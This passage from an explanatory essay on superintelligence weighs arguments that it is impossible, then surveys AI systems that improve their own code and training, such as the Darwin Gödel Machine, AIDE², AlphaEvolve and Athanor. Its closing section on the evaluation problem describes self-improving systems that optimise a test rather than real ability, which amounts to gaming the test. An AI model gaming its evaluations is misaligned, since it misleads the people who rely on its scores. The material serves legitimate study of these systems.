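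According to Bostrom, the conjecture could be false if some technology is physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to develop. It could also be false if people were able to develop a technology but never did, even while the rest of science continued. He also notes that one could accept the conjecture and still expect development to end before everything is discovered.

The conjecture also falls short of "when, not if" because, even if true, it may show only that people will one day be able to build a superintelligence. Bostrom says that gaining a capability doesn't mean that anyone will use it. Japan, for example, could almost certainly build nuclear weapons and has chosen not to.

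In a shorter chapter with the same title and year, Bostrom asked people who doubt that radical new technologies will ever arrive whether they think such things are infeasible or only far off. He also asked whether they would still say never if humanity had two hundred years, or ten thousand. These questions are worth asking anyone who dismisses superintelligence because today's machines have weaknesses.

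Humanity may not have ten thousand years, however. The same chapter notes that the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of humanity failing to survive the next five centuries at 30%. Bostrom had argued that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster this century below 25%, meaning a disaster that would end intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He warned that people who see severe threats are more likely to write about them, so published estimates may be too high.

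### From possible to certain

These arguments all suggest that if superintelligence is possible and people keep trying to build it, it will eventually come. A simple calculation shows under what conditions this follows. Suppose that each year, if nobody has built one yet, there is some chance that somebody will. The figures here are invented to show the logic and aren't forecasts.

If the chance of somebody building a superintelligence is always 2% a year, the chance that nobody has built one after a century is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%, so the chance that somebody has is about 87%. After two centuries it is 98%, and it keeps approaching certainty.

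Now suppose the yearly chance halves every decade, from 2% in the first to 1% in the second, 0.5% in the third, and so on. The total chance of success never passes about 33%, even though people never stop trying and success never becomes impossible. The table also includes a slower decline, in which the yearly chance is 2% divided by the number of the decade, giving 2%, 1%, 0.67%, 0.5%, and so on.

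| Years from now | Always 2% a year | Slow decline | Halves every decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 50 | 64% | 37% | 32% |
| 100 | 87% | 45% | 33% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 65% | 33% |

In the last column, all the future decades together give only about the same total chance as 20 years at the original 2%. With the slow decline, the total looks similar at first, but it never levels off and eventually gets as close to 100% as you like. The total approaches 100% only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit. So something that is possible and pursued becomes certain in time if the yearly chances stay level, rise, or fade slowly enough.

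The yearly chance of building superintelligence could dwindle if researchers had already found the easy ideas, if investors gave up after a series of failures, or if a ban became harder to evade each decade. It could rise if computing kept getting cheaper or AI took over more of the research. A rise seems more likely at the moment, but whether superintelligence is a matter of when depends on the whole future, and a few years of progress are weak evidence about that.

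The chance that superintelligence ever arrives is also lower if something could end the work for good. Suppose the chance of arrival is a constant 2% a year, and the chance of a disaster that permanently stops the work is 25% per century, or about 0.29% a year. Superintelligence then has about an 88% chance of ever arriving, however long one waits. (The 25% comes from Bostrom, but he also counts disasters that a superintelligence might cause.) Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence is impossible also can't put the chance of its arrival above 90%.

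"When, not if" therefore requires that people keep trying and that the yearly chance of success doesn't shrink too fast. Harris's first assumption and Chalmers's equivalence premise depend on whether superintelligence is possible. The extension premise depends partly on how AI systems can improve themselves, for instance by rewriting their own code. The amplification premise depends on whether such improvement would speed up, level off or stop. Forecasts bear on how large the yearly chance is. Harris's claim that people will keep going, the phrase "absent defeaters" and the condition in Bostrom's conjecture all raise the question of whether people could decide not to build superintelligence.

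## Could superintelligence be impossible?

Some people think superintelligence is impossible. If they are right, Harris's first assumption or one of Chalmers's premises is false. Most of their arguments are meant to show that a machine can't equal a human mind. In a few, they grant that a machine could equal us but deny that it could far surpass us.

### Gödel's theorem

The most ambitious argument comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that for any formal system F that covers basic arithmetic, we can write a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true.

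The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this against machines in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in two books, in 1989 and 1994. In outline:

1. Whatever a computer can prove, some formal system can prove.
2. If that system is consistent, it can't prove its own Gödel sentence.
3. A human mathematician can see that the sentence is true.
4. So no computer has all the abilities of a human mathematician.

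The third step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can normally prove that conditional statement itself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the mathematician has to know F is consistent to assert G. This may be possible for a simple system, but a system that captured everything a mathematician can prove would be far too complicated for anyone to know it was consistent. Even experts misjudge much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and Bertrand Russell then found a contradiction in it.

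People have blind spots of the same kind. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but nobody would conclude that he was less intelligent than the rest of us.

Even a sound version of the argument would concern only one peculiar ability. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement connected with prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Lean is a formal system with its own Gödel sentence, but that didn't prevent the proof.

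Penrose also concluded that if mathematicians do something no computer can do, their brains must use a physical process that no computer can simulate. He suspected one involving the collapse of quantum states. Genewein and colleagues mention his proposal as a dissent from the widely accepted view that a computer can simulate any physical process with finite resources. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the quantum states Penrose's proposal requires would break down in the brain within about a ten-trillionth of a second, far too quickly to affect thought, though Penrose's supporters dispute the figures. If Penrose were right, digital computers might never equal humans, but engineers could still try to build a machine that used the same physics as the brain.

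### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of early AI, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that experts mostly don't follow rules. An experienced driver doesn't work out a safe distance from a formula, and a good host can't write down rules for when a joke would be rude. Rules also need interpreting. "Stop if someone is about to cross" is useless without a sense of who is about to cross, and a further rule for judging that would need interpreting too. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of experience in a shared world. He argued that computers have only rules, so they would never acquire common sense.

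Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his time. Researchers wrote facts and rules by hand, and their programs failed in situations nobody had foreseen. But in 1950 Turing had already distinguished between following a rule of conduct, as a driver does by stopping at a red light, and being governed by laws of nature, as the driver's neurons are by the laws of chemistry. Language models follow rules mainly in the second sense. Every step is arithmetic, but the models learned from examples how to tell a joke from an insult, without a programmer writing rules for it. Dreyfus later accepted that neural networks avoided part of his objection, though he doubted they would generalise as people do without similar bodies and needs.

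*Situation Perception* (Yuan and Chua, 2026) similarly argues that language models cannot build an internal simulation of a situation, act on it, and revise it when the world turns out differently. This is how an infant learns that hidden objects still exist. The paper proposes three tests: predicting where a dropped apple will go, working out the rules of an unfamiliar game without a manual, and recognising that someone else holds a false belief. The second closely resembles ARC-AGI-3, whose games GPT-6.2 Astra can already solve with a suitable scaffold. Yuan and Chua think engineers should add situation perception and sketch a design for it, so their argument is against the current approach rather than the possibility of superintelligence.

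### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols, copies out the ones the book prescribes, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position. A program only manipulates symbols according to their shape, and that is not enough to grasp what they mean, as minds do. He concluded that running a program is not enough to give a machine a mind.

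The most common reply is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, leave the room, and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers continue to disagree about this.

The dispute makes little difference to whether ASI is possible, because Searle assumes that the man in his story answers as well as a native speaker. Suppose the rulebook were good enough for him to produce better drug designs than any chemist, better legal arguments than any lawyer, and better work than any expert in virtually every other field. The room would then be a superintelligence by the usual definitions, which consider only what a system can do. Searle would have refused to call it intelligent, and in a 2014 review of Bostrom's book he objected that computers have no real intelligence or motives, but this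 objection would not make the drugs less effective.

Whether a machine understands or feels anything matters a great deal for how people should treat it. But it would affect whether ASI is possible only if some tasks required understanding, and in that case machines should keep failing at those tasks.

### A proof that nobody could build it?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), unlike these philosophers, offer a theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a program with human abilities could exist, but they argue that nobody could find it.

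They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. The engineer must produce a program, below some maximum size, that responds to situations in a human-like way. The program has to do only slightly better than random guessing, and the method may fail on most attempts. If a situation allows 1,000 possible responses and people might give any of four, random guessing would pick a human-like response 0.4% of the time.

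The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive a supply of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and a promise that one of two things is true: either some short, fast program answers every question correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. You have to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method:

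1. Give the method questions and answers from the puzzle, as if they were situations and human responses.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh questions. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
3. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

A learning method that could build human-like AI efficiently would also solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Almost all experts believe that is impossible, though nobody has proved it, so they would conclude that no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that the computation needed to build human-like AI becomes "astronomical" as situations approach real-life complexity, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy". But NP-hardness alone doesn't determine how fast the required computation grows. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies exponential growth for some NP-hard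 problems, but it is also unproven.

The first step has a bigger problem. A method that learns well from human behaviour may be useless on the puzzle's data, which could come from almost any process that a computer can run efficiently. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof uses no facts about people. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection, the same reasoning would show that computers can't learn to label them, although they have done so since 2012. It would even show that computers can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

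The theorem establishes that no fast method can learn from *every* such source of data. Some sources, such as answers scrambled by a cryptographic function, are impossible to learn from quickly. Human behaviour is much more orderly; a chess player's moves, for example, always obey the rules of chess. One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including one that scrambles answers. Guerzhoy replies that people have too little working memory to do this in their heads. They would write down the intermediate steps, and a machine given those steps might learn the task much more easily.

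Language models are further evidence against applying the theorem to people. If human behaviour were as hard to learn as the worst cases, models should do no better than chance in complicated situations. Yet they give plausible replies in long conversations, where a random string of words would almost never make sense. Van Rooij and colleagues expect this resemblance to human behaviour to break down under rigorous testing. It often does, but a model can make strange mistakes and still perform far better than chance.

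The theorem is also about imitation, and a superintelligence doesn't have to imitate anyone. Stockfish plays chess better than people without playing like them.

Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger argument against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They say that anyone who claims a search is bound to succeed should be able to point to a feasible procedure that will find what is being sought. Guerzhoy, who doesn't claim to have shown that human-level AI is feasible, agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable.

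### Too complex to model

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from physics and mathematics in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence comes from the brain and body together, which form a complex system, as do economies and the weather. Such systems keep changing, depend on their history and surroundings, and never settle into a stable pattern that a sample of past behaviour could reveal. Computers can run only mathematical models, and nobody has mathematics that can model such a system accurately, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer can have human-level intelligence.

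Complex systems are very hard to predict. But the argument that this makes superintelligence impossible assumes that engineers must model the brain accurately to match what it does, and aircraft designers didn't need an accurate model of a bird to build a plane. Even an emulation of a particular person's brain would only have to say something that such a person might say, not predict exactly what that person would say next.

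Landgrebe and Smith treated open-ended conversation as a leading example of what machines would never master. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, then say which was human. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Fooling a stranger for five minutes isn't the same as mastering conversation, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines can't master it in principle.

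### Are people near the ceiling?

A more modest sceptic could accept that human-level machines are possible but argue that they couldn't become much more intelligent than us. Chalmers found this unlikely for intelligence as a whole, and the brain's constraints support him, since it runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal. There could still be little room for improvement in particular fields.

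Chess shows that people can be much further from perfect play than they think. After centuries of study, the best players might have seemed close to it, but programs are now far stronger. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best programs are now rated roughly 3600. Human and program ratings aren't strictly comparable, but a 700-point gap on a single scale would give Carlsen an expected score of under 2%.

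The limit on how efficiently matrix multiplication, a basic operation on grids of numbers, can be done is now known exactly. When you double the width of the grids, the method taught in school takes eight times as many steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about seven times as many, and by this year researchers had reduced that to about 5.2. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI's system found a method in October that takes about 4.8, and proved in November that no method can keep doing better as the grids grow. (The exponent is exactly 9/4.) By this measure, people had already achieved most of the possible improvement, and a more intelligent machine couldn't improve on the new figure.

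The best possible performance is far above human level in some fields and close to it in others. If it were close in many important fields, a machine could transform science without meeting the strictest definitions of ASI, which require it to *far* exceed humans in virtually all domains.

### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a different reason machines might stop near human level. Current models learn mainly from what people have written, and so from concepts people have already formed. The "abstraction barrier" is the hypothesis that such systems can recombine these concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. If so, a single model might be superhuman only in speed and memory.

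Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the paper, formulated the hypothesis. He argues that a machine can't discover new basic concepts through computation alone, because only a being with experiences can connect symbols to physical reality. His argument resembles Searle's, except that he predicts something a machine will fail to do.

Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. That seems right, but no single person could have done it either. It took humanity centuries and a great many observations. Demis Hassabis has proposed a fairer test, giving an AI what Einstein knew in the early 1900s and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. In 2025 he said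 the answer was clearly no.

The mathematics of 2026 gives some evidence about the barrier. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods give. Proofs in this area often use a code, which writes information with so much repetition that checking a few places can reveal whether the whole is valid. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes text messages in which she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She would have expected the long code or the short code, but she described this one as "some alien craziness".

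She also found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, and complained that it cited earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't apply. She still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code. Human researchers still had ideas too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone result amid rumours of the AI proof.

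In another case, an AI evidently wasn't limited by what experts believed, since it found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had claimed couldn't exist. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians now think the paper was wrong, and that one of them expects the discovery to lead to a "little bit of a zoo" of related objects.

These results count against the idea that models only rearrange what people have written. Whether they break the barrier depends on what counts as a new concept. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing space of ideas, and creating a new space. They place AI's achievements, including new theorems, mostly in the first two groups. The bizarre new code, for example, is a new instance of a familiar kind of object, and it solved a problem that people had defined. By this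 standard, no AI has created a new space of ideas as Einstein did, though very few people have either.

Mathematics also avoids half of the difficulty, since a computer can check a proof. New concepts about the physical world have to be tested in experiments, which take time. Genewein and colleagues therefore think that the barrier, if it is real, could limit the growth of machine intelligence to the pace of laboratory science. They suggest that systems could get past it by learning from acting in the world instead of mainly from text, or that many human-level systems could work together and far exceed us as a group, even if no single system did.

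### Limits on any intelligence

Some limits apply to every possible mind. They rule out a machine that knows everything and can do anything. But a superintelligence only has to outperform people, who face the same limits and are mostly far from them.

The speed of light limits how quickly a computer's parts can exchange signals, but it still leaves room for computers much larger than a brain. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres per second and cross ten centimetres of brain in a millisecond. Light covers 300 kilometres in that time, so a computer the size of a small country could in principle exchange signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does.

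The physical limits on energy use also allow far more computation than matching the brain seems to require. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts could power about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith roughly estimates that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to match the brain. Even if each operation erased 1,000 bits, a machine at Landauer's limit could do about 7,000 times as many on the same power. Nobody knows how to build a machine that efficient.

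Mathematics sets limits that better hardware can't remove. A two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row has a determinant, ad − bc, and a permanent, ad + bc. For larger grids, the determinant stays fairly easy to calculate, while the permanent becomes extremely hard. In November Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's width, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This limit, which an AI helped to establish, applies to any AI.

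Such limits usually concern exact answers in the worst case. If the grid contains no negative numbers, a method from 2004 can approximate the permanent as closely as you like in a feasible time. Genewein and colleagues give chess as another example. No machine will ever play provably perfect chess, because it would have to search too many possible games, but programs beat every human without searching them all. They add that nobody can generally tell in advance how well a hard problem can be approximated, so we can infer little from these limits about whether an ASI could, for example, cure ageing.

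Logic sets limits beyond Turing's result about programs that run forever. Some true statements have proofs too long for any machine or human mathematician to write down. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes statements whose shortest proofs are doubly exponential in the length of the statement. Numbers that grow this fast soon exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 10⁸⁰. For example, 2 to the power of 2⁹ is about 10¹⁵⁴.

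Unpredictability may narrow a machine's lead over humans more than any other limit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors keep growing. If they doubled every two days, a superintelligence with measurements 1,000 times more accurate than ours could forecast only about 20 days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. It might be far better than any meteorologist at designing instruments and building models, and still be unable to predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year.

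## How can an AI system improve itself by rewriting its own code?

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that designs a better machine. AI researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for the general idea that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Several groups have built small working versions. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that leading AI companies think autonomous self-improvement is near.

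For a language model, "rewriting its own code" can mean several things. The program that runs the model is fairly short, and a better version of it would mostly just run faster. The model's abilities come from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can read those like code and correct the mistakes. An AI could therefore work on four different parts of the system:

- **The scaffold** is the code around the model. An AI can edit it in minutes and often find out within hours whether the change helped.
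- **The training code and data** determine what a model learns. A change to them does nothing until somebody trains a new model, which can take months for the largest ones.
- **The weights** could in principle be edited directly. According to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey on a Chinese technology site, a model with 27 billion weights edited its own and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it hadn't seen. It improved for eight rounds in a row, but the same method did nothing for smaller models or damaged them.
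- **The chips** limit how much the system can calculate. The same survey reports that OpenAI improved chip designs by up to about 14% with AI, on a combined measure of power use, speed and area. A factory still has to make the chips.

### Design, data and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues sort recursive improvement in another way, by comparing it with how humans became more capable.

*Genetic* improvement changes a system's design, including its code and chips. Human genes change very slowly, but a program can edit its own design at any time. Genewein and colleagues therefore think design changes could matter much more for AI than genetic changes have mattered for humans since our species appeared.

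*Memetic* improvement accumulates useful data, much as human culture accumulates books and tools. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi, went from random to superhuman play this way, without anyone changing its design. It looked ahead through many possible moves to find better ones than its neural network would have picked without searching, then trained the network on the results. The improved network made the next round of searching more effective.

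*Cooperative* improvement comes from division of labour. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. A group of AI agents could similarly save computing power by specialising, then use the savings to run more agents with narrower specialities. Today's groups hardly do this yet. Their "specialists" are often copies of one model with different instructions, and the groups gain mostly from working in parallel.

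### The Gödel machine: proof before every change

The strictest design for a self-rewriting program comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may change any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is an improvement. It starts with four components:

- a problem solver, possibly a mediocre one, that deals with the outside world;
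- a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life;
- a list of axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, what is known about the environment, and the utility function;
- a proof searcher.

The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher tries out many small programs, each of which builds a proof from the axioms.
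2. These programs can also write a candidate replacement for some or all of the machine's code.
3. The searcher checks whether any proof ends in one particular statement: *switching to this replacement now gives a higher expected utility than continuing to run the current code*.
4. If it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The replacement can rewrite everything, including the proof searcher.
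5. The new code takes over, and if it still contains a proof searcher, the search for the next improvement begins.

Some of these proofs could be short, because the machine only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. For example, a replacement that makes part of the program twice as fast and takes almost no time to install is clearly worth having, whatever the exact rewards are.

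According to Schmidhuber's main theorem, every change the machine makes is "globally optimal". Suppose the machine finds new code today that would double its speed, but would find much better code next week if it kept looking. Before switching, it must prove that switching today is better than continuing to run its current code, which would lead it to the better code next week. It therefore can't accept a small gain that would prevent a larger one.

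That guarantee holds only if the axioms are consistent, and only relative to those axioms, the utility function and the original proof searcher. It also doesn't ensure that the machine will ever find a change to make. By Gödel's theorem, some helpful changes may be unprovable from the machine's axioms, and the machine has to ignore them. Schmidhuber thought this shouldn't worry us, since humans "cannot do much either" without a proof. But engineers often adopt unproven improvements because they can test them.

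Even where a proof exists, finding it could take impractically long. The searcher divides its time so that longer programs get much smaller shares. If programs are built from ten possible instructions, one that is 30 instructions long gets 1/10³⁰ of the time. On a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second, the searcher would need about 32,000 years for each step of the successful program. Schmidhuber proves that this search is as fast as possible apart from constant factors, but those can be as large as 10³⁰, as in this example.

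The axioms are another obstacle. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI agent that writes code. The tool sounds useful, but it might confuse the agent, depending on how its language model was trained and what else the agent is doing. To prove that the tool helps, the machine would need axioms from which it could derive how a model with billions of weights will respond to future tasks.

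### The Darwin Gödel Machine: testing instead of proof

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system makes a change, runs the new version on a set of programming tasks, and records how well it does. This resembles evolution, in which mutations also aren't checked in advance.

The system begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a simple scaffold. The agent has only two tools. It can run commands, and it can view or overwrite a whole file, but not a single line. Each cycle then has five steps:

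1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. High scores raise an agent's chances, and having already produced many working "children" lowers them.
2. **Find a weakness.** Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and describes one general improvement.
3. **Change the code.** The parent carries out this improvement on its own code, which produces a child.
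4. **Run the benchmark.** The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to 200 in total.
5. **Keep the result.** Any child that works and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

In the first step, each agent's chance of selection is proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

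An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four children, its weight would be 0.1. An agent that solves only 20% and has no children gets about 0.05, so the system still returns to weak agents occasionally. This proved useful, since the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had modified themselves to edit individual lines with a new tool, make several attempts at each task, and use a second model to pick the best attempt.

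Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system, each with one feature missing. The Polyglot figures here come from a smaller set of tasks, on which the first agent scored 14%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

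The second row best shows how much self-improvement contributed. In that version, the agents being changed got better at coding, but the agent changing them did not. That version still gained 19 of the 30 percentage points that the full system gained on SWE-bench, so ordinary trial and error accounts for most of the improvement, and self-modification for at most about a third. The archive mattered more, since the system hardly improved without it.

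The comparison isn't quite even, because the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the versions without self-modification or an archive cost about $10,000 each.

The underlying model stayed fixed throughout. On SWE-bench, the first and last agents both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same weights, so the system improved its tools and working methods but not the model itself. Some of those improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. The best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, transferred less well, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by only 1.3 points.

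### Agents that rewrite more of themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change its rules for choosing which agents to modify and which new agents to keep. It also relied on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding gets better at improving itself. Later systems have relaxed one or the other. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search using the results of all of an agent's descendants, because an agent with a mediocre score may still have descendants that score well. *Hyperagents* (2026) combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the changes in a single program, so the system can also revise its procedure for self-improvement.

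The most thorough test so far comes from Weco AI, a company that sells AI research agents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built AIDE², a system to improve an agent that does AI research. One agent proposes changes to the code of another. The changed agent then works on problems such as training a small model or designing an algorithm, with a fixed budget for each. The system keeps a change only if it raises the average score on data that the changed agent never sees.

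Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 changes and kept seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own product, which human engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat that product on four benchmarks that were not used to select the changes, including one about weather forecasting. Weco makes both agents, so a replication by another group would be useful.

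Most of the accepted changes would be familiar to an engineer. The original agent always worked on its best solution so far and reread its entire history at every step. The final agent switched between five approaches, tried a new one on its best solution every five steps, and read a short summary instead of the full history. This made its instructions to the model about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks, so it could make more attempts for the same money.

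The language models again stayed fixed. Srikanth and colleagues also did not establish that an improved agent is better at making further improvements. When they put one in charge of the process, it did about as well as the human-engineered agent, and three runs of each were too few to tell whether either was better.

### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training Gemini

A better scaffold can't give a model abilities it lacks altogether. To add new abilities, AI has to improve how people build models. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, was an early example of this with measured savings.

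AlphaEvolve evolves programs to solve a problem the user sets. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model then alters some of the better programs found so far. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the system saves only correct programs with high scores and uses evolutionary techniques to preserve some variety.

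Google used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a 23% faster way to do a matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%. The overall saving was much smaller than 23% because, on those figures, the operation took up only about a twentieth of the training time.

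Gemini models proposed these changes, so a model helped make its successor cheaper to train. But people chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and decided to use the result.

AI can also work on the training method itself. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI worked with Oxford and Cambridge on a system in which a language model invents ways to train language models. The model devised and wrote the code for DiscoPOP, a method for teaching a language model which of two answers people prefer.

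### Four agents train a small model

In the strongest public experiment of 2026, AI systems carried out a whole stage of model development, called post-training. A newly trained "base" model can only continue a text, and post-training turns it into one that follows instructions and solves problems. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this job to four copies of Claude Opus 5.5. Each copy had eight graphics processors and started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small public model with 4 billion weights. The copies could use public data but not a stronger model as a teacher, and nobody gave them research advice.

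In 104 hours, and for about $12,000, the agents brought the model up to the level of the version that Qwen's own developers had released in July 2025:

| Model | Six tests the agents could see | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| Agents' version | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Developers' version | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The last two are effectively tied. Under the settings the agents had worked with, the developers' version was ahead by 0.3 points. The results on the hidden tests matter more, because the agents didn't know about those tests and so couldn't have tailored the model to them.

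The agents combined known methods. They trained the model on published examples of step-by-step reasoning, then rewarded it for answers that a program could check. They merged the weights of models that different agents had trained, and had the model learn from its own output. After the first 21 hours, every new record drew on the work of several agents.

They also showed weaknesses. All four settled on the same public dataset within an hour and tested few alternatives, as one would expect from copies with the same blind spots. They inspected the format, length and difficulty of their training examples but rarely checked whether the answers were right. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) distinguishes between carrying out a research strategy and revising it, and cites earlier criticism that research agents have poor scientific taste and settle on an idea too soon. Practice may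 help. Lvu (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, turned published research into 281 exercises designed to teach models this kind of work.

Claude Opus 5.5 trained a far smaller model here, not its own successor. It used some data from other strong models, and the result caught up with an existing version. To reach superintelligence this way, agents would have to train models better than themselves.

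AI already helps build its successors at AI companies, though people remain involved. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to a company statement cited in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* by the Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026). At Google, AI writes over 75% of production code, according to 虎嗅网, but only 11.9% of code changes go through with very little human interaction.

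Independent research systems also keep some decisions away from the AI. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) compares several of them. In AutoResearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent can redesign a model and its training procedure, but it can't change the data loading, the evaluator or the five-minute limit on each run. In another system, people approve each training run and decide which versions to keep.

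### The evaluation problem

All these systems except the Gödel machine depend on a test. They get better at whatever the test measures, which may not be what their builders care about. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible reasons recursive self-improvement might stall.

Chance alone can make a new version look better than the original. Suppose a system produces 80 new versions of an agent, none of them any better than the original, and each has an even chance of solving any given task. On a test of 60 tasks, the luckiest version would probably score about 66%. A system that relied on such scores would appear to improve steadily without getting any better. Testing on more tasks and fresh data reduces this risk but costs more. In a 2026 study cited by 虎嗅网, checking the changes accounted for 75% to 94% of the cost of self-improvement.

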